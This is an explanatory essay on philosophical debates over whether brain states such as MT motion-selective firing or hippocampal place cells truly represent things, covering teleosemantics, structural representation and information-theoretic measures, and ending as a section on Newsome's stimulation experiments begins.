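# Realism and Non-Realism about Neural Representations

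## What a neural representation is and what realism about it claims

A neural representation is a state or pattern of activity in a nervous system that researchers take to stand for something, such as a direction of motion, a face or a place. For example, neuroscientists say that certain neurons in MT, an area of the cerebral cortex that processes visual motion, represent the direction in which things move. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such statements. Realists hold that some brain states do stand for things, regardless of what anyone says about them, and that there is good reason to believe so. Non-realists deny part of this, qualify it, or decline to commit to it. A non-realist can accept every recording from MT, because the disagreement is over whether "represent" describes a further fact about those neurons or serves some other purpose for the scientists who use the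 word.

The usage is older than cognitive science, the mid-twentieth-century movement that put internal representations at the centre of psychology. In 1873 the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson wrote that "nervous centres do not represent muscles, but very complex movements", which started a long argument about the motor cortex. Some authors credit him with bringing the word into brain science. Ward doubts this in *Muscles or Movements?*, because the neurologist F. M. R. Walshe traced the modern usage to the German physiologist Johannes Müller, writing in the 1830s. According to Chirimuuta's *Synthesis of contraries* (2019), Hughlings Jackson combined a reflex theory of the nervous system with Herbert Spencer's ideas about evolution. His use of "represent" is therefore weak evidence that he meant anything a present-day realist would defend.

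### From firing rates to contents

In the recordings behind the MT claim, clusters of MT neurons fire faster when something in view moves in their preferred direction and slower when it moves in the opposite direction, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, an article on electrical stimulation of the visual cortex. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports that the vast majority of neurons in the area have such a preference and that they lie in orderly columns perpendicular to the cortical surface. One column might, for example, prefer leftward motion.

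Anyone who calls that column's firing a representation has to distinguish its vehicle from its content. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan 2018) defines the vehicle as the physical state or structure that carries the content. Here the vehicle is the raised firing rate, and it produces all of the representation's effects, since a downstream cell responds to the impulses that reach it, whatever they mean. The content is what the representation is about, and it determines when the representation is accurate. For the column, the content might be that something is moving left in a certain part of the visual field. Vehicle and content can vary independently, as they do in written language. The letters g-i-f-t spell a word for a present in English and a word for poison in German, while "7" and "VII" look different but mean the same number.

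Content is not enough by itself. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, also require a functional role: a representation stands in for something so as to guide behaviour with respect to it, as a representation of the yogurt in your refrigerator guides what you do about the yogurt. In a standard laboratory task, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and reports their overall direction by moving its eyes to a target. If the monkey's brain uses the column's firing to choose the target, the firing has a role of the right kind. (Experimenters have tested this by stimulating such columns with electric current.)

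A representation's content determines both when it is accurate and when it is mistaken. Thomson and Piccinini give the example of a sensory state with the content that a small dark spot is moving left. If the spot is moving upward, or if there is no spot, the system has misrepresented its surroundings. So the content can't simply be the object in the world. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection ‘locating representations in the brain’*, make the same point by noting that a thought about the Tooth Fairy has a content even though she does not exist.

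A representation can be wrong, which separates it from a mere correlation. In the loosest scientific usage, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, which means anything on which it statistically depends. In this sense, your heart rate represents your level of excitement. But a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes will reach left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their internal states carry as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses, and nothing in that information marks either person's states as wrong.

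Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about people who see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose a brain area responds to a socket exactly as it does to a face. Its activity then carries reliable information that either a face or a face-like object is present, and it is never wrong if we take it as a signal of either one. To call the response to the socket an error, we need another standard of correctness, such as one based on what the activity is for, and theories of content are attempts to supply that standard.

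A similar difficulty arises in MT, where most neurons respond selectively to binocular disparity (the small difference between the two eyes' images, which is a cue to depth) as well as to direction of motion. The same firing can therefore carry information about both depth and motion, so its correlation with direction does not by itself make direction its content.

### Four claims inside realism

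Realism about neural representations is a package, and its opponents reject different parts of it. The parts are these:

- There are vehicles: neural states that do the work of a representation and that scientists can pick out without first knowing what they mean.
- These vehicles have contents, so they can be accurate or mistaken.
- The contents do not depend on anyone's interpretation.
- There is good reason to believe all of this.

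The claims about vehicles, contents and independence concern what exists (ontology), while the claim about good reason concerns what anyone is justified in believing (epistemology). The ontological claims could be true even if nobody is yet justified in believing them.

The claim about vehicles is stronger than the claim that neurons fire, which nobody disputes. *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) describes vehicles as having formal, functional or physical properties by which cognitive mechanisms can manipulate them. A philosopher might deny that any pattern of firing fits this description. They would then have to deny neural content too, because nothing would carry it, but they could still accept other kinds of content. It could still be a well-supported fact that the monkey sees leftward motion, even though no particular pattern in its brain means "leftward",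 if seeing is something the whole animal does.

Someone else might accept the vehicles but deny that they have content. On this view, the column's firing is a distinct, repeatable state that other brain areas use, but it isn't accurate or inaccurate about anything. Thomson and Piccinini attribute a similar position to the linguist Noam Chomsky, on which internal states exist and we sort them by what we take them to represent, but the states themselves have no semantic content.

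Other critics dispute the independence claim. Thomson and Piccinini list the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Robert Cummins as holding that representations are real and play a functional role, but that their content is a matter of interpretation. Printed symbols do get their meaning from people. For example, ">" means "greater than" because people introduced it for that purpose. Robins and De Brigard call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" is the philosophers' word for aboutness. A realist can't say that all brain states get their meaning this way. People can give meaning to marks only because they have mental states that already have meaning, so some intentionality has to be original.

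Denying independence does not make content arbitrary. Egan denies it, but points out that nobody could justify reading a system's states as stock index prices unless those states tracked the market. Affirming independence still leaves considerable room for human choice. Scientists may draw the boundaries of a category by convention even when the properties they group do not depend on minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* notes. A realist could also accept it if the content of the column's firing turned out to depend on what the monkey needs or does, because the monkey is using the signal, not interpreting it as a neuroscientist does.

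The remaining position is that vehicles, contents and independence may all be real, but the evidence can't establish that they are. Whether this is reasonable caution or excessive doubt depends on a much older dispute about what we are justified in believing when a theory succeeds.

### Scientific realism and its rivals

Scientific realism is the view that we should believe in the entities that our best-supported theories posit, whether or not anyone can observe them. Here, something is observable if people can perceive it with their unaided senses under favourable conditions, so planets and platypuses are observable but proteins and protons are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the view into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of minds, scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and the best of them amount to knowledge.

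Scientific realism leads to realism about neural representations only if the best theories of the brain posit states with contents. According to Drayson, both sides in the long debate over representations appear to accept scientific realism, but they disagree about whether the best theories posit such states.

The oldest alternative to realism is instrumentalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives the example of Copernicus's astronomy, which put the sun at the centre. Cardinal Bellarmine regarded it as a useful instrument for getting the appearances right, while Galileo thought that the planets really orbit the sun. Traditional instrumentalists went further than Bellarmine and held that claims about unobservable things have no literal meaning. Many philosophers now use "instrumentalism" more loosely.

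Constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, is more moderate. Van Fraassen agrees that theories are literally true or false. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about observable things. A constructive empiricist could use the MT claim to design experiments and confidently expect the monkey's eyes to go left, while remaining agnostic about whether any firing stands for leftward motion.

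This helps most non-realists less than it may seem to. Drayson notes that philosophers with this strict notion of observation deny that we observe even cells through microscopes. They would be as agnostic about action potentials (the electrical impulses that neurons fire) as about representations. Somebody who believes in action potentials but not in contents therefore needs an argument specifically against contents.

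Scientific realists usually argue for unobservable things by inference to the best explanation. They find a hypothesis that would explain some data, judge that it does so better than the available rivals, and conclude that it is probably at least roughly true. For MT, the data are that the firing varies with the direction of motion and that the monkey's choices vary with the firing. The hypothesis is that the firing represents direction. The comparison with rivals is the vulnerable step, because an obvious rival is that the firing is only a link in a causal chain from the eye to the eye muscles. A realist has to show that content explains something the causal chain does not.

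Realists also use this form of inference on science as a whole. In Hilary Putnam's "miracle argument", the success of our best theories would be miraculous if they were far from the truth. Some critics reply that this commits the base rate fallacy. Imagine a test that never misses a disease and wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, then out of a thousand people about a hundred healthy ones test positive along with the one who is ill, and a positive result means only about a 1% chance of illness. In the same way, a theory's success reveals little unless one knows what share of theories are true, and nobody has an independent way to count them. (John Worrall answers that the objection relies on a misleading translation of the argument into probabilities.)

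Peter Achinstein argues that a compelling argument for any particular entity has to come from the evidence about that entity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with Jean Perrin's 1908 case for molecules. If Achinstein is right, the general success of neuroscience gives little support to the MT claim, which has to rest on the experiments on MT.

### The positions side by side

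Whether scientists should keep talking about representations is a separate question from whether representations exist. For example, scientists predict how real gases behave by treating them as ideal gases, which they know do not exist. Hochstein's *When Naturalisms Collide* quotes two philosophers who take a similar view of representation. Adrian Downey argues that representation can be indispensable to explanation without existing, and Alex Rosenberg argues that attributing intentionality can be indispensable "even when its attributions are false". The main positions on these questions are as follows.

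| Position | Are there vehicles? | Is content independent of interpreters? | What may we believe? | Should the talk be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes | That some neural states are representations | Yes, as literal description |
| Eliminativism | No, only neural activity | There is no neural content | That representations do not exist, or that mature science will not need them | No, at least not in the long run |
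| Instrumentalism | Left aside | Left aside | That the claims work for prediction and control | Yes, while it works |
| Fictionalism | Not literally | No, content belongs to the fiction | What the fiction helps to predict, but not the fiction | Yes, as a useful fiction |
| Deflationism | Yes | No, theorists assign it for explanatory purposes | The theory of the mechanism, including its vehicles | Yes, as a gloss on that theory |
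| Constructive empiricism | Possibly | Possibly | Only what the theory implies about observable things | Yes, within an accepted theory |

Egan's view, deflationism, fits neither realism nor fictionalism. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* as a challenge to both camps. Eliminativism covers two theses that are easily confused. One is that there are no neural representations. The other is a prediction that mature science will do without them, which could in principle come true even if they exist, because scientists could stop mentioning them. A person can also take different positions on different claims about the brain, such as realism about the representation of motion direction in MT and fictionalism about some more ambitious claim.

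Hochstein himself doubts that one can separate the question of usefulness from the question of existence. One of his examples is the "cognitive map", which the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 to explain how rats find their way through mazes. On a reading that Hochstein takes from Tyler Delmore, Tolman worked in a behaviourist tradition that ruled out internal representations, and he meant the map as a metaphor. John O'Keefe and his colleagues later took it to be a literal map in the hippocampus. Each researcher's view of what could exist shaped the theory, the experiments and the standard of success. This is good evidence that answers in one column of the table influence answers in another, but the questions are still distinct, because two people who agree that the cognitive map is useful can disagree about whether there is one.

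### Beliefs, desires and computation

In the philosophy of mind, "eliminativism" often refers instead to the view that there are no beliefs or desires. Its best-known defenders, Paul and Patricia Churchland, argued that our everyday psychology of beliefs and desires is a false theory that neuroscience will replace, but they accepted neural representations. Thomson and Piccinini cite Patricia Churchland's 1992 book with Terrence Sejnowski as one of the few philosophical works to suggest that experiments support the existence of such representations. A belief is an attitude to a whole proposition, such as the proposition that it will rain, and the firing of a column in MT is simpler than that. One can also accept beliefs and reject neural representations, by treating a belief as a state of the whole person. The puzzle about where content comes from arises in both disputes, which is probably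 why people confuse them.

Whether the brain computes is also a separate question from whether it represents. On Egan's account, a physical system computes addition if there is a mapping f from its types of physical state to numbers such that, whenever states p₁ and p₂ cause the system to go into state p₃, f(p₃) = f(p₁) + f(p₂). This condition does not depend on the system's surroundings, so a pocket calculator adds in the same way whether its user is counting sheep or dollars. A neuroscientist could therefore hold that MT computes some mathematical function of its inputs and deny that its firing is about motion. Something can also represent without computing, as a paper map of a city does.

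The disputes overlap in one respect. Egan's condition assigns numbers to physical states, and she counts those numbers as "mathematical content", which she distinguishes from content about edges, surfaces or the positions of limbs. Anyone who rejects every kind of content but still holds that the brain computes will therefore need a definition of computation that doesn't involve content.

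## What realists say makes a neural state a representation

A realist who says that the firing of an MT column represents leftward motion has to explain what makes it a representation, and not just one more event between the eye and the eye muscles. The philosopher William Ramsey made this demand explicit in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* and named it the job description challenge. His idea is that "representation", like "pump", is a word for things that do a certain job. According to Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, a neural state has to meet two conditions to earn the word:

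- Content: the state is about something.
- Function: the system that contains the state uses it as a representation.

Ramsey thinks that philosophers have worked mostly on content, but that function is the more pressing problem. We might have a theory of what a state means if it is a representation and still not know whether it is one.

To meet the condition on function, one has to describe in causal or mechanical terms how the state's content matters to what the state does. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) draws two constraints on such a description from Ramsey's book. The role has to be recognisable from things we already call representations, such as maps, books and compass needles. It also has to be neither so easy to play that nearly everything plays it, nor so hard that useful cases are excluded. Ramsey also asks that describing the state as a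 representation bring an "explanatory benefit". Suppose some structure in the brain works much as a battery does. Facchin points out that saying its charge represents how much longer a process can run would add nothing, and it might lead researchers to look for a code where there is only stored energy.

### Why a detector may be only a relay

Neuroscientists often call a neuron a detector (an edge detector, for example) because it fires reliably when a certain condition obtains. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that this notion of representation fails the challenge. One of his examples is the firing pin of a gun, and the argument runs roughly like this:

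1. A firing pin that touches the cartridge makes it more likely that someone has pulled the trigger.
2. Gun makers include the pin because of this connection, so responding to the trigger is the pin's job.
3. The pin does not represent the trigger. It only passes on a push.
4. So a thing can have the job of responding reliably to a condition without representing that condition.

On this view, a detector neuron is also a "causal mediator". It makes one thing happen when another does, and its supposed content plays no part. Ward adds Ramsey's example of the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections though nobody thinks its job is to represent them. If we count all such cases as representation, Ramsey says, the claim that cognition involves representations becomes the "remarkably boring thesis" that cognition involves states triggered by specific conditions.

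Not everyone accepts this. *Representation Re-construed* agrees that it is absurd to say that rusting iron represents water and oxygen, but questions whether cognitive scientists really use so thin a notion. Robert Rupert, whose reply Facchin discusses, thinks that a detector can be a representation if it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour through distinctively cognitive processing. A gun is not such a system. But Rupert gives only a couple of examples of such processing, which leaves it unclear what counts as distinctively cognitive. Predictive coding, for instance, is now a popular model of the brain, but it began as a way to compress data. According to Artiga (2026), philosophers remain divided between liberal views, on which detectors can qualify as representations, and stricter ones.

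Ramsey argues against the inference from "this cell responds to X" to "this cell represents X", but he does not argue for eliminativism. He holds that the notions of representation in classical computational theories of the mind meet the challenge, and *Defending Representation Realism* (Ramsey 2021) argues for realism over deflationism.

### Why information alone cannot be wrong

Theories of content usually start with information. Thomson and Piccinini define a state S as carrying the information that P if S raises the probability that P, i.e. if Pr(P | S) > Pr(P).

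Suppose dots move left on 50 of 100 trials and right on the other 50, and an MT column fires strongly on 80% of the leftward trials and 10% of the rightward ones. The column then fires strongly on 40 + 5 = 45 trials, 40 of them leftward, so strong firing raises the probability of leftward motion from 50% to about 89%.

On five trials, the column fires strongly but the dots move right. Nothing in the definition makes this a mistake, because strong firing still makes leftward motion more probable. As with the face-like sockets, the firing may perfectly indicate something else on all 45 trials, namely the activity of the cells that drive it.

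The philosopher Fred Dretske at first used a stricter definition, which required that Pr(P | S) = 1. A state that carries information in this sense never occurs without the condition it indicates, so it can't be wrong about that condition. Facchin uses the example of the sea. Its level indicates the position of the moon but cannot misrepresent it, even when a storm pushes the water higher.

### Functions as a standard of correctness

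Teleosemantics bases the missing standard on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, so it fails if it stops pumping but not if it only stops making the noise. Likewise, a neural state can fail to perform its function or that of the system that produces it.

Thomson and Piccinini define sensory and motor representations separately. Suppose a system R in an animal produces a state S.

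- Sensory: S represents that P if R has the function of producing S so that S carries the information that P and can guide the animal's behaviour with respect to P.
- Motor: S represents that P if R has the function of producing S so that S causes P to come about.

The blind spot of the eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no photoreceptors, can cause a sensory error. The primary visual cortex (V1) still maps that part of the visual field, and its cells there appear to use cues around the edges to fill in what is missing. If you look at a bar with a gap that falls exactly on the blind spot, these cells respond as they would to an unbroken bar. This activity carries the information that the bar continues, because most bars do, and the visual system has the function of producing it to guide behaviour towards what is there. The activity misrepresents the scene because this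 bar has a gap.

For motor states, by contrast, the world has to match the state. In spinal paralysis, the brain still produces commands to move, but they fail to reach the muscles properly. Suppose a patient's motor cortex produces a state whose function is to make the hand pick up an orange, but the hand stays still. The state's content is still "pick up the orange", because the motor system has the function of bringing that about, and the failure is in execution. This is a natural way to describe such patients, since researchers can extract the intended movement from the motor cortex and use it to control a prosthetic limb.

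Both definitions allow for error, but they may still count too many states as representations. Ward argues that a state is not a command merely because it reliably triggers a behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract, but on Ward's view it does not represent the instruction "contract". Similarly, the heart's contractions distribute oxygen without representing an instruction to do so. Yet both seem to fit the motor definition, since each has the function of causing its effect. Thomson and Piccinini restrict their definitions to an agent's "representational system". But that excludes the heart only if we already know which systems are representational, which is what Ramsey was asking.

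Ward's own proposal is that a state directs behaviour as a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in the premotor cortex, for example, might produce a grasp with whichever fingers and from whichever starting position the situation requires. The proposal depends on how finely one divides behaviours, because a heart that can beat 80 or 90 times a minute also has, in a sense, two ways to move blood. Ward acknowledges this problem and sketches two replies. In one, what counts as a different behaviour depends on what scientists are trying to explain. Realists should be wary of this reply, because it makes a state's status as a representation depend on who is explaining it.

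### Neander, Millikan and Shea

Teleosemantic theories differ over which functions determine a state's content. For sensory states, Thomson and Piccinini follow Karen Neander, who ties content to the information that a sensory system has the function of carrying. Ruth Millikan focuses on the system that uses the state. On her account, a producer sends a representation that enables a consumer to perform its own function, and the content is roughly the condition that must hold for this to work. These approaches can assign different contents to the same neurons, as they do for the cells in a toad's brain that respond to prey.

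Nicholas Shea's 2018 account starts from a task that the whole system performs. As Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, explains it, the account has three parts:

- The system has a task function, which is a beneficial outcome that it produces stably and across varied circumstances. Natural selection, deliberate design or learning can give it this function.
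- Its internal vehicles stand in exploitable relations to features of the world that matter for the task. The relation may be a correlation or a structural match.
- The system processes these vehicles in steps that suit those relations, so that together the steps amount to an algorithm for performing the task.

Content comes from the relations that explain how the system performs its task. This gives a way to decide whether firing in MT represents depth or direction of motion. Suppose a monkey has learned to get juice by looking in the direction dots are moving. The firing's correlation with direction explains how the monkey gets the juice and its correlation with depth does not, so for this task the content is direction. An experimenter chose the task, but whether the monkey has learned it is a fact about the monkey, so the content does not depend on how anyone interprets the firing.

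Unlike Millikan, Shea does not fix content by what a consumer needs, and he does not require a later part of the brain to "read" the vehicle. Unlike Neander, he gives structural matches the same standing as correlations, and he starts from what the whole system achieves rather than what its sensory part has the function of detecting.

Burnston accepts much of this but objects to the assumption that each step of the algorithm has its own physically distinct vehicle. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to several features of a task at once, so researchers can't assign each feature its own group of cells. Instead, they look for patterns in the activity of the whole population. Burnston concludes that these patterns can be the vehicles, which would preserve realism about vehicles without requiring a separate place in the brain for each content.

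### The rat's map of a maze

Many realists think structural representations have the best chance of meeting Ramsey's challenge, because they seem to work like maps, and maps are plainly representations. A vehicle V is structurally similar to a target T if some parts of V, and some relations among them, can be paired with parts and relations of T so that when a relation holds among parts of V, the paired relation holds among the paired parts of T. For example, if the dot for the station on a street map lies between the dots for the church and the bridge, the station lies between the church and the bridge.

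The standard neural example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains place cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. If cell A fires at the entrance to a maze, cell B at the first turning and cell C at the far end, then A and B tend to be active together but A and C do not, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the pattern of distances. Williams and Colling (2017), in *From symbols to icons*, argue that a single place cell, though it looks like a detector of the rat's location, functions as a representation only because it belongs to this larger network.

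An old objection is that a thing can resemble something without representing it. A map of London, for example, resembles itself and countless other things it doesn't represent. Williams and Colling reply that representation involves three things: a vehicle, a target and a system that uses the vehicle to deal with the target. The map represents London for someone who uses its resemblance to London to get to King's Cross.

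The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski builds this into a demanding account, which Facchin summarises in four conditions:

1. V is structurally similar to T.
2. The system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards T.
3. V can be decoupled from T, so that the system can use V when T is not acting on it.
4. The system can detect errors in V.

A street map meets all four conditions. You can use it to plan a trip from another country, and if you get lost following it, you can discover that it is wrong. The rat's map seems to meet at least the decoupling condition, since place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes while the rat is asleep or planning where to go.

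### Does the resemblance itself do any work?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that the similarity between the rat's map and the maze is a cause of the rat's success in finding food. They use James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed only X would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity, and Y is how well the rat finds food. They imagine putting a rat in a maze that it has already learned and altering which of its place cells fire together, so that the map fits the maze less well. If the rat is exploiting the similarity, it should find food less reliably, in proportion to the loss of similarity.

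One objection is that the experimenter has changed only the map, so the map's structure is the cause and its similarity to the maze has no causal role. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer by distinguishing what the rat does from whether it succeeds. If the change makes the rat turn right instead of left, it will miss the food in the old maze but would reach it in a mirror-image maze. The map's structure explains the turn, but to explain the success we have to mention how similar the map is to the maze.

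This is a good reply, but it shows only that success depends on a relation between the rat's brain and its surroundings. A non-realist can accept that and say that the relation is fit, as between a key and a lock, and that calling it accuracy adds nothing. The experiment is also imaginary, and *Neural representations unobserved* (2023) argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in neural activity.

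Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also need to separate maps from detectors, because detectors resemble their targets too. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its shapes matches the order of temperatures. They answer that the thermostat doesn't depend on this resemblance. It would still work if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, provided that each shape switched the furnace to the right setting. A map with its places scrambled like that would be useless. They add that a detector only reacts, whereas a map helps to control behaviour from within, as satellite navigation guides a driver who doesn't know the city.

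### Facchin's smoke alarm

Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. If detectors fail the job description challenge, meeting those conditions isn't enough to pass it.

Every detector is structurally similar to its target, as the thermostat shows. Facchin uses order in time to argue that the thermostat also exploits such a similarity. If the temperature goes through three values in one order and the strip goes through the matching shapes in another, the strip will have the wrong shape at some moment and the thermostat will malfunction. The thermostat therefore depends on at least one similarity, the one between the two sequences. Detectors in robots meet the remaining conditions. One robot had to track a moving target, and when the target was out of view, a touch-sensitive unit that fed its own noisy output back into itself started the robot spinning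 in search of it. Another robot had units that responded to the mismatch between its sensory input and the input the rest of its network predicted, which is a simple form of error detection.

Facchin then describes an imaginary smoke alarm that meets all four conditions. Fires in the building produce toxic fumes that linger near the floor, where the ceiling detector can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which charges while the detector senses a fire and then keeps the alarm ringing until the charge runs out. A longer fire produces more charge and more fumes, so the charge matches the amount of fumes without any contact between them. The engineer also adds a timer that silences the alarm if a heat sensor finds no fire, which corrects false alarms. The capacitor now satisfies the four conditions, even though it only supplies power to the bell.

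The argument from order in time is weaker. The sequences match only because the strip has the right shape at each moment, and the thermostat responds to each shape without comparing it with the one before. Shea makes a similar point about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Even if higher-pitched calls happened to go with taller predators, the monkeys would respond to each call by itself and wouldn't use the order of pitches. Facchin replies that the calls still have to come in the same order as the predators, but they will if each call is correct when it is made.

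The capacitor is harder to dismiss because it doesn't need the argument from time. More charge makes the bell ring for longer, and more fumes require a longer ring, so the device does depend on a match between two orderings. Someone who thinks the four conditions are sufficient could accept that the capacitor is a very simple representation. Facchin objects that adding the timer did not change how the capacitor works, so it's hard to see why it should have turned a battery into a representation. One could also argue that the challenge is a bad test because nothing passes it. Facchin answers that other kinds of representation may still pass, such as the states that stand for the inputs and outputs of a computation.

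The capacitor therefore leaves realists with a choice. They can accept representations in simple devices and give up the idea that the word marks out anything special about minds, or they can find a further condition that the rat's map meets and the capacitor does not. Either way, a realist about a given neural state has to establish the following:

- Researchers can pick out the state, in one cell or across a population, without assuming what it means.
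- The state carries information about a specified condition, has the function of bringing that condition about, or has internal relations that match specified relations in the world.
- The animal uses this connection, so that altering the state changes how the animal behaves towards the condition, and its success depends on how well state and world match.
- Evolution, learning or something else in the animal's own history gave the state this function, whatever the experimenter is interested in.
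- There is a situation, which one can describe in advance, in which the state would occur and be mistaken, or in which a command would go unfulfilled.
- Describing the state as a representation explains something that describing it as a relay does not.

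## What experiments on neural representation measure

Experiments can address some of these requirements more directly than others. A neuroscientist can measure how closely a cell's firing follows the motion of dots, and alter the firing to see what the animal does. It is less clear what measurement would reveal a standard of correctness. In surveys, neuroscientists report a good deal of uncertainty about which findings are evidence of representation.

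In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence researchers use into four dimensions. They consider a neural response r, a feature s it might represent, and other features n that researchers might confuse with s.

- Sensitivity: r carries information about s.
- Specificity: most of the variation in r reflects s.
- Invariance: for a given value of s, r does not depend on n.
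- Functionality: the brain uses the information about s that r carries.

Take the fusiform face area, a region of the visual cortex. Its activity is sensitive to faces if one can tell from it whether a face is in view, and specific to them if little besides faces changes it. It is invariant to viewing angle if a face has the same effect from the front as from the side, and functional if later stages of processing rely on it. (In medical testing, "sensitivity" and "specificity" mean how often a test correctly flags the ill and clears the healthy, which is mathematically quite different.)

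### Entropy and mutual information

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance have exact formulas, which use two ideas from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a variable x:

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that x takes the value xᵢ, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result. The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains once we know y.

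Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

It is the same in both directions, so y tells us as much about x as x does about y. I(x;y|z) is the same reduction when we already know a third variable, z. With these quantities, Pohl and colleagues define the following:

- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)
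- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

All three run from 0 to 1. If sensitivity is 1, we can infer the feature from the response without error. If specificity is 1, we can infer the response from the feature. If invariance is 1, once we know s, learning n does not help us predict the response.

### Ripe apples and red apples

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the formulas with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record a neural response. Suppose there are 100 apples, half of them ripe, and colour matches ripeness in 90% of cases. Then 45 apples are ripe and red, 5 are ripe and green, 45 are unripe and green, and 5 are unripe and red. Suppose also that the neural response depends only on colour and is strong for red apples and weak for green ones.

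Before we look at the response, our uncertainty about ripeness is H(s) = 1 bit. After a strong response, the apple is 90% likely to be ripe, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A weak response leaves the same amount. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits, and the sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53. A researcher who had not thought about colour could use the response to judge ripeness correctly for 90 of the 100 apples, and might well report a representation of ripeness.

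Holding colour fixed changes the result. All 50 red apples produce a strong response, whether or not they are ripe, so the response carries no information about ripeness among red apples. It carries none among green apples either. The sensitivity conditional on colour, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), is therefore 0 / 0.47 = 0.

Invariance to colour is also 0. Among the ripe apples, 45 produce a strong response and 5 a weak one, so H(r|s) is about 0.47 bits. Colour accounts for all of that variation, so the formula gives 1 − 0.47/0.47 = 0.

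Compare this with a response that follows ripeness itself but goes wrong at random for 10% of apples of either colour:

| Measure | Response that copies colour | Response that follows ripeness with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness, colour held fixed | 0 | 0.45 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |

The two responses are equally sensitive to ripeness and differ only on measures that include colour. A researcher can rule out only rival features that someone has thought to measure. It helps to choose apples whose colour and ripeness vary independently.

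Specificity can change while sensitivity stays the same. Suppose the response also has a separate component that varies with the person's alertness, adding 1 bit of variation unrelated to the apples. Its sensitivity to ripeness is still 0.53, but H(r) is now 2 bits, so its specificity drops from 0.53 to 0.27.

Researchers disagree about what neurons in the parietal cortex represent when they respond to the number of items in view. In some experiments, these responses were the same for sights and sounds, which suggests that they represent number. In others, the number an area responded to most depended on the size of the items, so the area may represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on whether number matters for the task.

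### Why decoding a feature does not show that the brain uses it

Researchers usually estimate sensitivity with a decoder, a statistical model that predicts the feature from the recorded activity. If it predicts better than chance on new data, the activity carries information about the feature. If it fails, a better decoder might still succeed. But researchers build the decoder, and the brain might have no mechanism that does the same job.

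Suppose activity spills over from the brain area that tracks an apple's ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision to eat it. A decoder could read ripeness from the neighbouring area and even predict whether the person will eat the apple, though destroying that area would not change the choice. Information also can't increase along a causal chain. An early visual area must already carry any information about an object that a later area receives from it, and researchers have decoded the category of an object from early visual areas with sophisticated models. If decoding were enough for representation, the early areas would represent everything that later areas extract from them.

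Some researchers allow only simple decoders that compute a weighted sum of neural activity, because a single downstream neuron could do the same. If such a decoder succeeds, it is more plausible that the brain uses the information, but the result doesn't show that any neuron does.

In *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) argue that correlation is only one of four requirements for neural activity to count as a representation. The activity must also help to cause behaviour, the behaviour should fail without it, and there must be some account of when it misrepresents.

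Pohl and colleagues agree that functionality is a causal matter. The best test is to change the neural response directly, keep the stimulus and task the same, and see whether behaviour changes.

A mere relay could still pass that test. Ramsey's firing pin would do well on all four dimensions. Its position shows whether someone has pulled the trigger, little else moves it, it works the same way whoever is shooting, and pushing it by hand fires the gun. The formulas also don't identify errors, because they measure information, which provides no standard of correctness. Pohl and colleagues can't be faulted for this, because they say they did not design the framework to settle what a representation is.

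### Shifting a monkey's judgement with electric current

The best-known test of functionality is the MT experiment that Salzman, Britten and Newsome published in 1990. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it together with two related studies of MT.

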